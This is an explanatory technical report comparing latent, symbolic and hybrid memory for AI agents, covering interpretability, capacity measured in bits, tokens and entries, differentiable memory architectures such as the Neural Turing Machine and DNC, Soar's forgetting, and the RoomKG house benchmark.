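# Symbolic, neural and hybrid memory for agents: interpretability, capacity and performance

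## Latent, symbolic and hybrid memory, and how they are compared

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes part of its surroundings and chooses an action. It needs memory when the current observation leaves out relevant facts. Latent memory stores the past as learned numerical vectors without stated meanings. Symbolic memory stores it as discrete statements, such as facts or sentences, that a person can read. Many recent systems use hybrid memory, in which learned neural parts and explicit symbolic parts both store, select or retrieve content. Researchers often expect readable memory to perform worse or adapt less well, but whether it does depends a good deal on how they define interpretability and measure memory size.

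### One history, three memories

Suppose an agent in a simulated house sees only the room it is in, while people move about the house. It sees Sarah in the living room at step 4 and in the kitchen at step 10. At step 12, the agent is somewhere else and is asked where Sarah is. Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2026) work through almost exactly this kind of case in *Neuro-Symbolic Meta-Policies for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory under Partial Observability*.

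The house is a partially observable environment, meaning the current observation does not contain everything the agent needs to act well. At each step t, the world has a hidden state s_t, and the agent receives an observation o_t that reveals part of that state. The agent takes an action a_t, then the world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward r_t. The agent should maximise the expected sum of γ^t · r_t over time, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because o_t is not enough, the agent acts on a memory M_t, a limited summary of what it has observed so far. No memory can guarantee a right answer here, because Sarah may have left the kitchen at step 11.

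The same history can take three forms:

| Form | What the agent holds at step 12 | How an answer comes out |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM state | A vector such as (0.31, −0.84, 0.07, …) | A trained output layer gives each room a score |
| Triples | (sarah, at_location, living) and (sarah, at_location, kitchen) | A rule picks one of the matching facts |
| Sentence | "Sarah was in the living room at step 4 and in the kitchen at step 10." | A language model reads it together with the question |

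An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a neural network that updates a fixed-size vector with each new input. No single number in the vector has to represent a particular thing, such as Sarah or the kitchen. A knowledge graph is a set of triples, each of which states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The graph's nodes are named things, and the links between them are named relations.

The two triples about Sarah cannot both describe the present, so the store needs annotations, which are data attached to each fact. In Kim and colleagues' example, the living-room fact was added at step 4, was last used at step 11 and has been used five times. The kitchen fact was added at step 10, was last used at step 10 and has been used once. Choosing the most recently added fact gives "kitchen". Choosing the most recently used or most frequently used fact gives "living room", which is wrong if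 Sarah has moved.

Forgetting raises the same difficulty. Suppose the memory also holds the location of a floor lamp (added at step 2, last used at step 9, recalled three times) and has room for only K = 3 entries. To store a new observation, the agent must now evict an entry. Evicting the least frequently used fact removes the kitchen entry, which holds the latest information about Sarah, while evicting the oldest or the least recently used fact removes the lamp entry.

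### Where the neural and symbolic parts can sit

One hybrid design uses a learned controller to manage a store of facts. The controller decides what to store, retrieve and remove. In Kim and colleagues' version, a neural network reads the memory and picks a rule for answering, a rule for exploring and a rule for forgetting. It chooses each from three candidates, which gives 27 combinations, and ordinary code then applies the chosen rules to the triples. A companion paper, *Short-Term-to-Long-Term Memory Transfer for Knowledge Graphs under Partial Observability* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026), instead uses the network to decide whether to move each observed fact into long-term memory or drop it. Both versions store facts as triples. Experiments usually compare such hybrids with an end-to-end agent, in which one network learns everything from observation to action.

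A graph can also be part of a differentiable network, one whose output varies smoothly with its internal numbers, so that training can calculate how each number contributed to an error. Each node, such as Sarah or the kitchen, has a vector that the network recomputes in every round from the vectors of neighbouring nodes. In a relational network, an at_location link passes on a different signal from a link meaning "north of". After a few rounds, the node vectors are no longer readable, though the graph's layout still is. Kim and colleagues use such networks only to score their rules. The design would be much closer to latent memory if the answer came from the node vectors. Neural controllers that read and write vectors in an external store are closer still. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) finds that neural stores largely lack provenance, the record of where an item came from.

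In a third design, a language model reads notes or a graph. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) sorts these stores by structure: flat collections of snippets, single-layer structures such as graphs and trees, and layered structures with links between the levels. Neural components may search the store as well as read it. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) describes a graph of goals and their prerequisites. Software compares vectors to find the part of the graph relevant to a task, then writes that part out in plain language, and a language model plans from the text.

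The survey uses slightly different terms from those above. It calls explicit stores "token-level" memory, a category that includes image and audio units, which a person cannot simply read. It also distinguishes "parametric" memory, held in a model's weights, from "latent" memory, held in its hidden states. Both consist of learned numbers without written meanings, so both are latent in the broader sense used above.

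### Q-learning

Many of these controllers and end-to-end agents learn by Q-learning. The method estimates a value Q(x, a) for each situation x and action a: the discounted reward to expect from taking a in x and choosing well afterwards. After each step the program compares its estimate with a target,

y = r + γ · max Q(x′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, x′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. At the end of an episode only r remains. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between estimate and target. Meanwhile the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then a random one, so that it keeps trying alternatives. Under partial observability x cannot be the hidden state, and the memory takes its place.

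In this way, a decision about memory can get credit for a reward that comes later. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the agent receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Keeping the kitchen fact in memory at step 10 brings no immediate reward, but if it leads to a correct answer at step 12, the decision is worth 0.95², or about 0.90, with their γ of 0.95. They set γ to zero for the choice of answering rule because an answer is immediately right or wrong.

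### Readable, traceable, faithful

"Interpretable" can refer to at least three properties of a memory, and a system may have one without the others.

A memory is readable if a person can understand its stored content directly. The triples and the sentence about Sarah are readable, but the LSTM vector is not. Readable content is also easy to correct. For example, someone who knows that Sarah has gone out can delete both facts.

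A decision is traceable if one can follow it back to the stored entries and the rule that produced it. *Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in a Partially Observable Environment* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2024) presents agents with fixed rules and annotated triples, whose memory is enough to reproduce every answer, movement and eviction. When such an agent wrongly answers "living room", one can trace the error to a rule that prefers the most recently used fact, because the living-room fact was last used at time 11 and the competing fact at time 10. Decisions by a learned controller are only partly traceable. An inspector can see which rule it chose and what value it gave the alternatives, but the reason for those values lies in the network's weights.

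Stored content is faithful if it drives the agent's behaviour. Testing this requires changing the content and checking whether the behaviour changes, because reading it is not enough. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of language-model agents in four frameworks. Behaviour changed markedly when they emptied or replaced raw records of earlier attempts, but often hardly changed when they corrupted the condensed lessons drawn from those records or replaced them with meaningless characters. Someone inspecting the memory would naturally read the lessons first, but would learn little from them about why the agent acted as it did.

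Other readable records pass the test. In the robot experiments of *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), the agent with its full memory chose correctly in all 202 task sequences. Shuffling the records cut correct choices to 51.5% and task success to 38.6%, about the level without any memory.

Researchers can run the same kind of test on vectors. For robot models that turn images and instructions into movements, *TTT in VLA Models* (2026) describes replacing the memory of the correct history with that of an incorrect one while keeping the current image, robot state and prompt fixed. If the choice of target changes, the memory affects that choice, whether or not anyone can interpret the vectors. A probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact from the vectors, is a weaker test. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a successful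 probe shows that information can be decoded but not whether the model uses it.

Memory that can be inspected can still contain false information. Leung and colleagues warn that a language model may silently mark a prerequisite as met when it is not. An auditor would then see nothing wrong with the path through the goal graph, even though the plan rests on a false belief.

### Entries, tokens and bits

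Capacity is the limit on what a memory can hold, and comparisons measure it in different units. Kim and colleagues count entries and vary the limit from 0 to 512. Counting entries is simple, but an annotated store can hold several entries for the same triple that differ only in their annotations. Kim and colleagues note that plain triples fit more facts within a fixed limit.

Language-model systems more often count tokens, the pieces of words that the models process, because tokens determine cost and how much the model can read at once. Alqithami gives every memory a weight in tokens and applies a forgetting policy when the total exceeds the budget, so one long note can displace several short ones.

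*Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) measures, in bits, how much information a recurrent network can store. It trains networks to memorise input–output pairs, computes the information that their outputs carry about the correct labels, and divides by the number of parameters. The result is the capacity of the weights after training, which is separate from how much information a hidden state carries from one step to the next.

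The size of a memory can look very different depending on the unit used to measure it. Kim and colleagues' RoomKG benchmark has 49 rooms and 36 things to locate. Identifying one room in 49 takes log₂ 49 ≈ 5.6 bits, so recording one location for each of the 36 things takes about 202 bits. A fact store needs 36 entries for this, or nearly 300 tokens if each entry is a short sentence of eight tokens. A vector of 64 numbers at 32 bits each nominally holds 2,048 bits, about ten times what the task requires, although the network may never learn to use them.

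If both systems are allowed 36 entries, a fact store with a good eviction rule could keep one location for every item. A network that reads its last 36 observed facts, at five or six facts per step, covers only the last six or seven steps. The unit used to measure capacity can therefore favour one system.

### The price of interpretability

Making memory readable is expected to reduce its efficiency or adaptability. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) describes text as easy to interpret and edit, but less information-dense than learned parameters. Kim and colleagues describe fixed symbolic rules as explicit but inflexible, and neural policies as adaptive but usually opaque.

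In a table of expected trade-offs, Leung and colleagues rate symbolic structures as inspectable, with low to medium adaptability. They rate templates distilled from experience as partly inspectable and highly adaptable, and procedures trained into a model's weights as not inspectable, with low adaptability. They present these ratings as conceptual expectations, not measurements. The least inspectable option is also rated the least adaptable, so even at face value the ratings don't show that making memory less inspectable makes it more adaptable.

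Research outside the study of memory has measured the drawbacks of interpretability. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, define them as a loss of predictive accuracy. Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, measure extra computation. They trained systems to classify sequences of eight handwritten digits according to a hidden list of if–then rules. A plain network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, reached a median accuracy above 98%. The readable alternative paired a network with an explicit rule list and evolved both over as many as 500 generations. It reached a median of 99.2%, but a mean of only 94.4%, because some runs got stuck. Typical accuracy was therefore about equal, but the readable system needed far more training. By their description, a generation contains roughly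 twenty candidate systems, each trained for five epochs, so one generation takes about as many epochs as the plain network's entire training. However, the task involves no memory over time, and the extra computation comes from searching for rules, which an agent given its facts and rules ready-made would not need to do.

Madsen and colleagues built language models that route predictions partly through named concepts, and compared them with ordinary models across a thousandfold range of computation. The constraint made performance slightly worse, by a fixed offset in the scaling trend that did not grow with model size.

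Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the idea of an inevitable trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin argues that when outcomes are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. The argument depends on both the noise and a class of simple models that can approximate the complex ones. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where the input usually determines the right answer. The simple models she describes also fit on an index card, while several hundred annotated facts do not, so the argument applies only loosely to agent memory.

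*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) offers a way to reconcile the two camps with a case analysis in which interpretability can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it. In learning theory, restricting the permitted models can lower accuracy by excluding the best one, or raise it by leaving fewer bad ones to choose by mistake when data are scarce.

Storing the past as triples is a restriction of this kind. Kim and colleagues conclude that adaptivity and inspectability need not be traded off in their setting, but observations there already arrive as triples, so the format loses nothing the agent has seen. An agent with a camera could lose information. For example, if the best clue to Sarah's whereabouts is that she had her coat on, a store whose only relation is at_location cannot record it.

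## How each kind of memory stores facts, and what limits its capacity

A memory of b bits can be in at most 2^b states, whether it holds vectors or facts. If an agent can encounter more than 2^b histories that each call for different behaviour, at least two of them will leave its memory in the same state, and the agent will then treat them alike. No training method can remove this limit. Most systems hold far fewer usable facts than the limit allows, because they must also be able to find each fact later and tell it apart from the others.

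### What the limit means in a house of 49 rooms

*A Neurosymbolic Benchmark for Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in Partially Observable Environments* (Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez, 2026) gives the sizes and rules of the RoomKG benchmark, which is small enough to work through. The calculations below are this report's own and use only those figures.

There are 49^36 ways to place 36 things in 49 rooms, so a full record takes the 202 bits mentioned earlier. If every arrangement is equally likely and the memory holds only 192 bits, the agent can get every location right in at most one of every 2^10, or 1,024, arrangements. But each question in RoomKG is about one thing, so the shortfall matters much less there, since 192 bits are enough to record 34 of the 36 locations exactly.

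A store of triples has plenty of room for this. The benchmark has 87 entities (the rooms, the things, the agent and a node that stands for any wall) and five relations (at_location and the four compass directions). That allows 87 × 5 × 87 = 37,845 different triples, so one triple carries at most log₂ 37,845 ≈ 15.2 bits, and 512 triples carry at most about 7,800. This overstates the capacity because it counts the order of the entries and includes meaningless triples such as (kitchen, north, sarah). An unordered set of 512 different triples carries only about 3,900 bits, and a triple that places one of the 36 things in one of the 49 rooms carries about 10.8 bits.

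Capacity in bits therefore does not limit a large store in RoomKG. The agent sees five or six triples per step, or 500 to 600 in a 100-step episode, so 512 entries hold nearly everything it has seen. The agent still does not know what moved after it left a room.

An agent might also need far fewer than 202 bits. Walls and objects in RoomKG follow fixed rules, so the step number alone determines where everything is. If an agent's weights encoded where everything is at each step, its memory would need to hold only the step number, which takes seven bits.

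### One vector for everything

A recurrent network carries all it remembers from step to step in one vector, h. At each step it computes

h_t = s(W_h · h_{t−1} + W_x · x_t + b),

where x_t is the new input, W_h, W_x and b are learned weights, and s is a simple function such as tanh, which keeps every number between −1 and 1. Each old fact passes through this formula at every step, and its influence tends to fade away or grow out of control. An LSTM protects old content by adding a second vector, the cell state c:

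c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

Here c̃_t is the proposed new content. The vectors f_t, i_t and o_t are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from x_t and h_{t−1}. They set how much old content is kept, how much new content is added and how much of the result passes to the rest of the network. If a forget gate f stays at 0.9, about 35% of a stored value is left after ten steps and almost nothing after a hundred. At 0.99, 37% is left after a hundred. To store Sarah's location for a whole episode, the network has to learn to keep certain gates very close to 1 until she appears in the input again.

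Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, put an LSTM into a Q-learning agent for Atari video games. The standard agent of the time, the Deep Q-Network, received the last four screens together and could use nothing older. Hausknecht and Stone's agent receives one screen at a time. Three image-processing layers reduce the screen to a vector. An LSTM layer combines this vector with its previous state to produce h_t, which a final layer turns into a Q-value for each action. The error in the Q-values trains all the layers together, so no one has to specify what the LSTM should remember.

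Hausknecht and Stone tested a recurrent agent on a version of Pong in which each screen goes blank with probability one half, so a window of four screens is entirely blank one time in 16. Even a visible screen doesn't show which way the ball is moving. The recurrent agent still played well, and some of its LSTM units responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall. However, a non-recurrent network that received ten screens at once had access to the same history, and they found no systematic advantage for recurrence in learning to play. On nine ordinary Atari games, the two kinds of agent did about equally well on average but differed widely on some games. The recurrent agent scored 2,875 against 519 on Frostbite, and 3,269 against 6,923 on Beam Rider. Recurrence helped more when the screens began to flicker only after training, as both agents got worse but the recurrent one kept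 more of its score.

Training can also limit how long a network retains facts. Hausknecht and Stone trained on random stretches of ten steps and reset the LSTM's state to zero at the start of each, which they note makes it harder to learn anything that depends on longer gaps. A network trained this way may fail to keep a fact for 50 steps even though its state has room for it.

What an LSTM can remember also depends on its inputs. *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2017) pairs each observation with an action before passing it to the LSTM. If several rooms in a house look alike, an agent that remembers its moves can work out which one it is in.

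### How much a recurrent network can use

*Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* puts numbers on two separate capacities. The first is the capacity of the weights, in bits per parameter. For a network that has memorised b random yes-or-no labels, the information stored is

I = b · [1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)],

where p is the fraction of labels that the network gets right. A network that gets 90% of 1,000 labels right has stored about 531 bits, since half would be right by chance. Across six architectures the result was 3 to 6 bits per parameter, and about 5 for larger networks.

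The second capacity is how much of the input the hidden state can keep. In a test where the network had to store a single input vector, this was roughly one real number per hidden unit. By that measure, the 64-number state from the earlier example, nominally 2,048 bits, would keep about 64 real numbers. That could be enough for the locations of 36 things, but a network that used one unit per thing would have to distinguish 49 levels in each unit and keep them distinct as new observations arrive.

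Plain recurrent networks had slightly more capacity than LSTMs but were far harder to train. The experimenters had to tune each network over hundreds or thousands of training runs to reach these capacities. They concluded that the differences reported earlier between recurrent architectures came mostly from training, and that memory for past inputs is not a practical limit on performance.

In RoomKG, a network can have enough parameters to store the whole timetable and still not learn it. A complete timetable needs one location for each of the 18 fixed things and 100 for each of the 18 moving ones, or about 10,200 bits. At 5 bits per parameter, that would take about 2,000 parameters. The smallest LSTM agent that Kim and colleagues trained has 11,573, but it scored far below the perfect score that knowing the timetable would allow. One likely reason is that training repeats a fixed sequence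 of 100 questions, which covers only a small part of the timetable.

### Separate slots

Making the state of a fully connected recurrent network larger is expensive, because doubling its size roughly quadruples the number of weights. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, avoided this by giving a network a separate memory: a table M with N slots, each holding a vector. The number of weights does not depend on N. A controller network reads and writes by spreading its attention over the slots. To read, it produces a weight w(i) for each slot, with the weights summing to 1, and receives the weighted average

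r = Σ w(i) · M(i).

To write, it first erases and then adds, again in proportion to the weights:

M(i) ← M(i) · [1 − w(i) · e] + w(i) · a,

where the vector e says which numbers to erase and a is the new content. Every slot takes part in every operation to some degree. This keeps the whole system differentiable, so that ordinary training can teach it where to read and write.

The weights come partly from content addressing. The controller produces a key k, and the memory compares it with every slot by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

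w(i) = exp(β · cos(k, M(i))) / Σ_j exp(β · cos(k, M(j))).

β sets how heavily the memory weights the best match. Suppose three slots have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With β = 1, they get weights of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so the result mixes all three. With β = 10, the best match gets 0.98. But if there are 127 other slots at 0.5, its weight at the same β falls to 0.30, and β must rise to about 20 to bring it back above 0.95. A slot memory can therefore fail to retrieve a fact stored among many similar ones, even when the fact's own slot is intact.

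The Neural Turing Machine can also address memory by position. It shifts the previous step's weights by a slot or so, then sharpens the result. Graves and colleagues trained networks to copy sequences of 1 to 20 random eight-bit vectors. An LSTM failed quickly on longer sequences. The Neural Turing Machine copied a sequence of 120 with a few small errors and one serious one, a duplicated vector that pushed everything after it back by a step. Its capacity was limited to 128 slots, and once they were full, new writes replaced old ones.

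Another of their tasks, associative recall, is closer to looking up a fact. The network sees a list of items, then one of them again, and must produce the item that followed it. The Neural Turing Machine reached almost zero error after about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM still had not after a million. The better version of the Neural Turing Machine was trained on lists of at most six items and was nearly perfect on lists of twelve.

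From the weights, Graves and colleagues could also follow step by step how the machine solved these tasks, although the vectors in the slots had no written meaning. During copying, it wrote each vector to the next slot, then read the slots in the same order. In associative recall, it wrote a compressed summary at the end of each item. When the query came, it recomputed the summary, used it as a key to find the matching slot, and moved one slot on to the next item.

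### The Differentiable Neural Computer

The Neural Turing Machine had no way to free a slot for reuse or keep blocks of data from overlapping. It also lost track of the order of its writes whenever it jumped to another part of the memory. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) addressed these problems with the Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC).

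The DNC keeps a usage value u(i) between 0 and 1 for each slot. Writing to a slot raises it, and the controller can lower it again after reading:

u_t = (u_{t−1} + w_{t−1} − u_{t−1} · w_{t−1}) · ψ_t.

Here w_{t−1} is the previous write weighting, and ψ_t falls towards 0 for slots that the DNC has just read and is now freeing. To find space for new content, the DNC sorts the slots from least to most used. Each slot's share of the write is one minus its usage, multiplied by the usages of all the less-used slots. With usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the shares are 0.9, 0.05 and 0, so nearly all of the write goes to the least-used slot.

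A table of temporal links, L, records the order of writes. L(i, j) is close to 1 if the DNC wrote to slot i right after slot j. Each write updates it by

L_t(i, j) = (1 − w_t(i) − w_t(j)) · L_{t−1}(i, j) + w_t(i) · p_{t−1}(j),

where p_{t−1}(j) says how far slot j was the last one written. Multiplying a set of read weights by L moves attention to whatever came next, and multiplying by its transpose moves attention back. Each read head, the part that carries out a read, mixes three options: search by content, step forwards or step backwards.

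If the DNC stores Sarah's two sightings in separate slots, a key meaning "Sarah's location" matches both about equally well, so it reads an average of living room and kitchen. It can follow a link from the older sighting to the newer one only if it wrote them one after the other. Otherwise, it has to learn to overwrite the older sighting or store the time with each one.

### What the DNC could do, and what its weights showed

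Graves and colleagues first tried the DNC on bAbI, a set of 20 types of question about very short stories. A story might say that John is in the playground and picked up the football, and then ask where the football is. The best single DNC had an average error rate of 3.8% and failed two types, with failure defined as an error rate above 5%. The best earlier system trained on all the types together had an average error rate of 7.5% and failed six. But training was unreliable, and over 20 runs the DNC's error rate averaged 16.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points.

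The graph experiments bear more directly on agent memory, because their inputs were triples. The network received a graph as a list of triples in random order, followed by a question. It trained only on random graphs, and Graves and colleagues then tested it, without retraining, on two real-looking ones:

| Test | Graph | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a seven-step route from a station | London Underground, 84 links | 98.8% |
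| Find a shortest path of four steps | London Underground, 84 links | 55.3% |
| Work out a four-step family relation | Invented family tree, 54 links | 81.8% |

The best LSTM tested reached only 37% accuracy on the first and easiest route-following lesson after almost two million examples, while a DNC reached 98.8% on the last lesson after about one million. The DNC was worse at planning than at lookup. It missed nearly half of the shortest paths on the Underground map, which ordinary search code always finds when given the triples.

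The write weights, which could be inspected directly, showed that the DNC put each triple in its own slot. While it answered a route question, one read head followed the temporal links through the list of instructions, and another used content search to find the stations. Reading the slots' contents required a trained decoder, so the experimenters trained a simple classifier on 40,000 stored vectors whose original triples they knew. At the last step of one route, the classifier decoded the search key as a triple with its destination missing, and the retrieved slot as the same triple with the destination "Tottenham Court Road".

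Storing one triple per slot uses little of the slot's space. Each label in these graphs was a number from 0 to 999, so a triple carried about 30 bits, less than a single 32-bit number can nominally hold, and a slot consists of many numbers. In practice, the number of slots set the limit. When Graves and colleagues varied the memory size of a DNC trained with 256 slots, the size of graph it could handle rose and fell with the number of slots, and it could use the extra slots without retraining.

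In a block-moving puzzle, the DNC first received several possible goals and only later a signal for which one to carry out. A classifier that read the memory slots holding that goal, just after the DNC had written them, could predict the DNC's first move with 89% accuracy. Predictions based only on how often each move occurred were 17% accurate. The memory therefore held part of a plan as well as the instructions.

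### Blurred and leftover memories

*Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) traced some of the DNC's failures to three faults in how it retrieves stored information.

The first concerns content search. A key usually specifies only part of a slot's contents, but cosine similarity compares it with the whole slot. Suppose a slot has 16 numbers of equal size, one of which is a tag marking the start of a sequence. A key containing only the tag has a similarity of 1 to the tag alone but only 0.25 to the full slot, because the other 15 numbers lower the similarity. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller produce a mask that leaves the irrelevant numbers out of the comparison.

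When the DNC frees a slot, it also leaves the old vector in place. Its usage table marks the slot as available, but a content search can still find the vector. In a task of storing and repeating many sequences in turn, the start marker of an old sequence interfered with the search for the current one. The original DNC failed the longer version of this task, but a version that erased freed slots and sharpened its links solved it perfectly.

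The third fault affects the temporal links, which blur with use. If each step puts 90% of the weight on the right slot, only about 35% remains there after ten steps. The remedy is to raise the weights to a power and rescale them to sum to 1. For example, cubing 0.9 and 0.1 and then rescaling gives about 0.999 and 0.001. The read weights showed that the network hardly used its forward links before the change and used them for every block afterwards.

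With the first two fixes, average error on bAbI fell to 9.5%, and results varied less between runs. The slots stayed the same size, so the gain came from finding and clearing content better. Csordás and Schmidhuber diagnosed the faults from the weights, but could not fully confirm their explanation of the repeated-sequence failure because the keys and written vectors were hard to interpret.

Processing speed also limits the size of slot memories. For N slots, the link table has N² entries, although Graves and colleagues found that keeping about eight links per slot worked just as well. Their experiments used at most 512 slots. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) points out that standard attention compares the key with every slot, so the computation needed for one read grows in proportion to the size of the memory.

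### Keeping the observations themselves

A simpler design keeps recent observations in a queue and leaves the work to the moment of reading. The neural agents in RoomKG do this. They turn each observed triple into a vector, keep the last K of them and drop the oldest when the queue is full. An LSTM or a Transformer, a network in which each item in a sequence can draw on all the others through attention, then processes the queue into vectors h_1, h_2 and so on. The question becomes a vector q, and the agent computes

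α_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j), c = Σ α_i · h_i.

The weights α show which observations contributed most to the summary c. A final layer uses c to choose one of 245 combinations, each pairing one of 49 answers with one of five moves. What this memory keeps is not filtered by usefulness, so another observation of an unchanged wall can displace Sarah's last known location.

If the queue is long enough to hold the whole history, however, nothing is lost. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with fixed-size states on the task of copying a string. The paper proved that a two-layer Transformer can copy strings of exponential length, while any model with a fixed-size state eventually fails. That failure follows from the counting argument. A random string of 1,000 letters carries about 4,700 bits, and a state with fewer bits cannot distinguish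 all such strings. Among pretrained language models, Transformers were also far better than state space models, which have fixed-size states, at copying and retrieving information from their input.

This seems to conflict with the conclusion of *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* that memory for past inputs is not a practical limit, but the tasks differ. A model that predicts the next word can often manage with a summary of the text, while copying requires every detail. Remembering where 36 things are falls between the two, since the agent can forget old locations but must recall the current ones exactly. The Transformer's advantage also depends on letting its memory grow with the input, whereas a queue capped at K entries has a fixed size.

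### What one search vector can and cannot find

Many systems store a vector for each item and retrieve the few items closest to a query vector. Their capacity is limited by geometry as well as by the number of bits. If the vectors have only two dimensions, cosine similarity depends only on their angles, so the two items closest to any query are always neighbours on a circle. With 36 items there are 630 possible pairs, but at most 36 of them are neighbours and can be retrieved as the top two. No query, however well trained, can retrieve the other pairs unless the items' own vectors change.

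More dimensions help a great deal. Each pair of items divides the possible queries into those closer to one and those closer to the other. The number of regions these divisions create limits the number of possible rankings, which for n items in d dimensions grows no faster than about n^(2(d−1)). The number of possible sets of k items grows roughly as n^k. So for any fixed d, once n and k are large enough, there are some sets that no single query can retrieve. With 64 dimensions, this calculation rules nothing out until a query has to return well over a hundred items, so the limit matters little for finding Sarah. It matters more for broad questions whose answers have little else in common, such as "which things have moved since yesterday?"

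A symbolic query has no such limit. A query for every triple with the relation at_location and the room "kitchen" returns exactly those triples, whatever they are. A system that uses vectors can also get around the limit by making several searches, as the DNC does with its multiple read heads.

### Where a symbolic store runs out

Repeated facts take up capacity in symbolic stores. In the RoomKG experiments of Kim and colleagues, repeated sightings help to fill the annotated agent's 512 entries within one episode, while the agent with plain triples ends up with about 300. The annotations' two time stamps, each with 100 possible values, together add at most 13.3 bits of information to an entry, almost as much as the triple holds.

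Contradictions also take up space, because the annotated store keeps outdated facts until they are evicted. Keeping them lets people inspect Sarah's past movements.

Absence is harder still to handle. Suppose the agent returns to the kitchen at step 11 and Sarah is gone. The observation lists only what is in the room, so no triple records her absence. Under RoomKG's rules, the old fact placing her in the kitchen stays in memory. If it is her most recent sighting, an agent that trusts the newest fact will still answer "kitchen" when asked where she is. In principle, the agent could avoid this mistake, because its memory records that it was in the kitchen at step 11 and contains no sighting of Sarah there at that step, but none of the three answering rules makes this comparison. The error is easy to trace, and a programmer could add a rule to fix it.

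The vocabulary also cannot express uncertainty. A RoomKG agent has five relations, and it cannot record that Sarah is probably in the kitchen, or that she is in either the kitchen or the pantry, until someone adds a relation for this. A recurrent state could in principle represent such uncertainty with intermediate values, if it affects rewards often enough for the network to learn to represent it.

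Search time matters little at 512 entries. In larger stores, an index that groups triples by subject and relation keeps simple lookups fast. Questions that combine facts are harder. To find any two people in the same room, a naive program would compare every pair of entries, which is already 130,816 pairs for 512 entries.

### Forgetting in Soar

Long-running symbolic agents have faced these problems for decades. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes one of the best-known designs. Soar keeps the current situation in a symbolic working memory. Its long-term memory has separate parts for procedures, general facts and past episodes.

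Early versions of Soar kept every rule they learned. As rules accumulated, checking them all against the current situation took longer, and could eventually take more time than the rules saved. Researchers documented this "utility problem" in Soar in 1990. One successful remedy was to delete rules that had gone unused for longer than a set time, which is similar to the least-recently-used eviction in RoomKG. Soar deleted these rules to save time, since the computer still had room to store them.

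A fact that goes unused may still be useful, and the research slides *Extending Semantic and Episodic Memory* describe a more careful approach, forgetting that preserves competence. Soar can drop an item from working memory when the long-term store of facts can help rebuild it later. The slides apply the same algorithms to learned procedures. This kind of forgetting delays the agent when it needs the item again, whereas eviction from RoomKG's only long-term store is permanent unless the agent sees the fact again.

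Goals are particularly hard to retain because an agent may have no reason to use one until it is time to act. Li and Laird (2013), in *Preemptive Strategies for Overcoming the Forgetting of Goals*, found that agents tend to forget goals that they have suspended for a long time. They had the agent retrieve and rehearse its goals, either at regular intervals or when something suggested that a chance to act was near, and tested these strategies on a simulated mobile robot controlled by Soar. Rehearsing at regular intervals requires no knowledge of the task but takes time for goals that are not yet relevant. Rehearsing on cue avoids this, but only if the agent can recognise the cue without remembering the goal.

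## A controlled comparison of graph memory with LSTM and Transformer agents

Kim and colleagues built RoomKG, the simulated house used in the calculations above, to compare different kinds of long-term memory under the same conditions. They tested four agents, each limited to K stored entries. Two keep a graph of facts and follow hand-written rules, and two use a neural network trained to act on a list of recent observations. The stronger graph agent answered 45.64 out of 100 test questions correctly on average, and no neural agent averaged more than 14.20. Readable memory clearly didn't prevent the stronger graph agent from outperforming the neural agents. It is harder to tell how much it helped, because the graph and neural agents also explore, decide and learn differently.

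### A house that runs to a timetable

The 49 rooms form a seven-by-seven grid. Eighteen objects, such as the bed and the floor lamp, never move. Another eighteen, all with people's names, can move one room per step. The house also has 36 inner walls that open and close on fixed schedules, each repeating after two to ten steps.

Each person has a fixed order of preference among five options (moving north, east, south or west, or staying put) and takes the first one that no wall blocks. If Sarah's list starts with east and then north, she goes north only when a wall blocks her way east. These movements are deterministic and the agent cannot affect them, so everyone follows the same 100-step path in every episode.

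At each step, the agent observes its current room as a set of triples, with one for what lies in each of the four directions, one for the agent's own location, and one for each object or person present. The agent starts in the library, with a wall to the north, the nursery to the east, the spa to the south and the sunroom to the west. At step 99, the library's north side leads to the foyer, so stored facts about the layout can go out of date, as can facts about people.

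The agent also gets a question about where one object or person is now. It answers with a room and chooses a move. The program scores the answer 1 or 0 before anything moves, then moves the people, the agent and the walls, in that order. An episode has 100 questions, so scores are out of 100.

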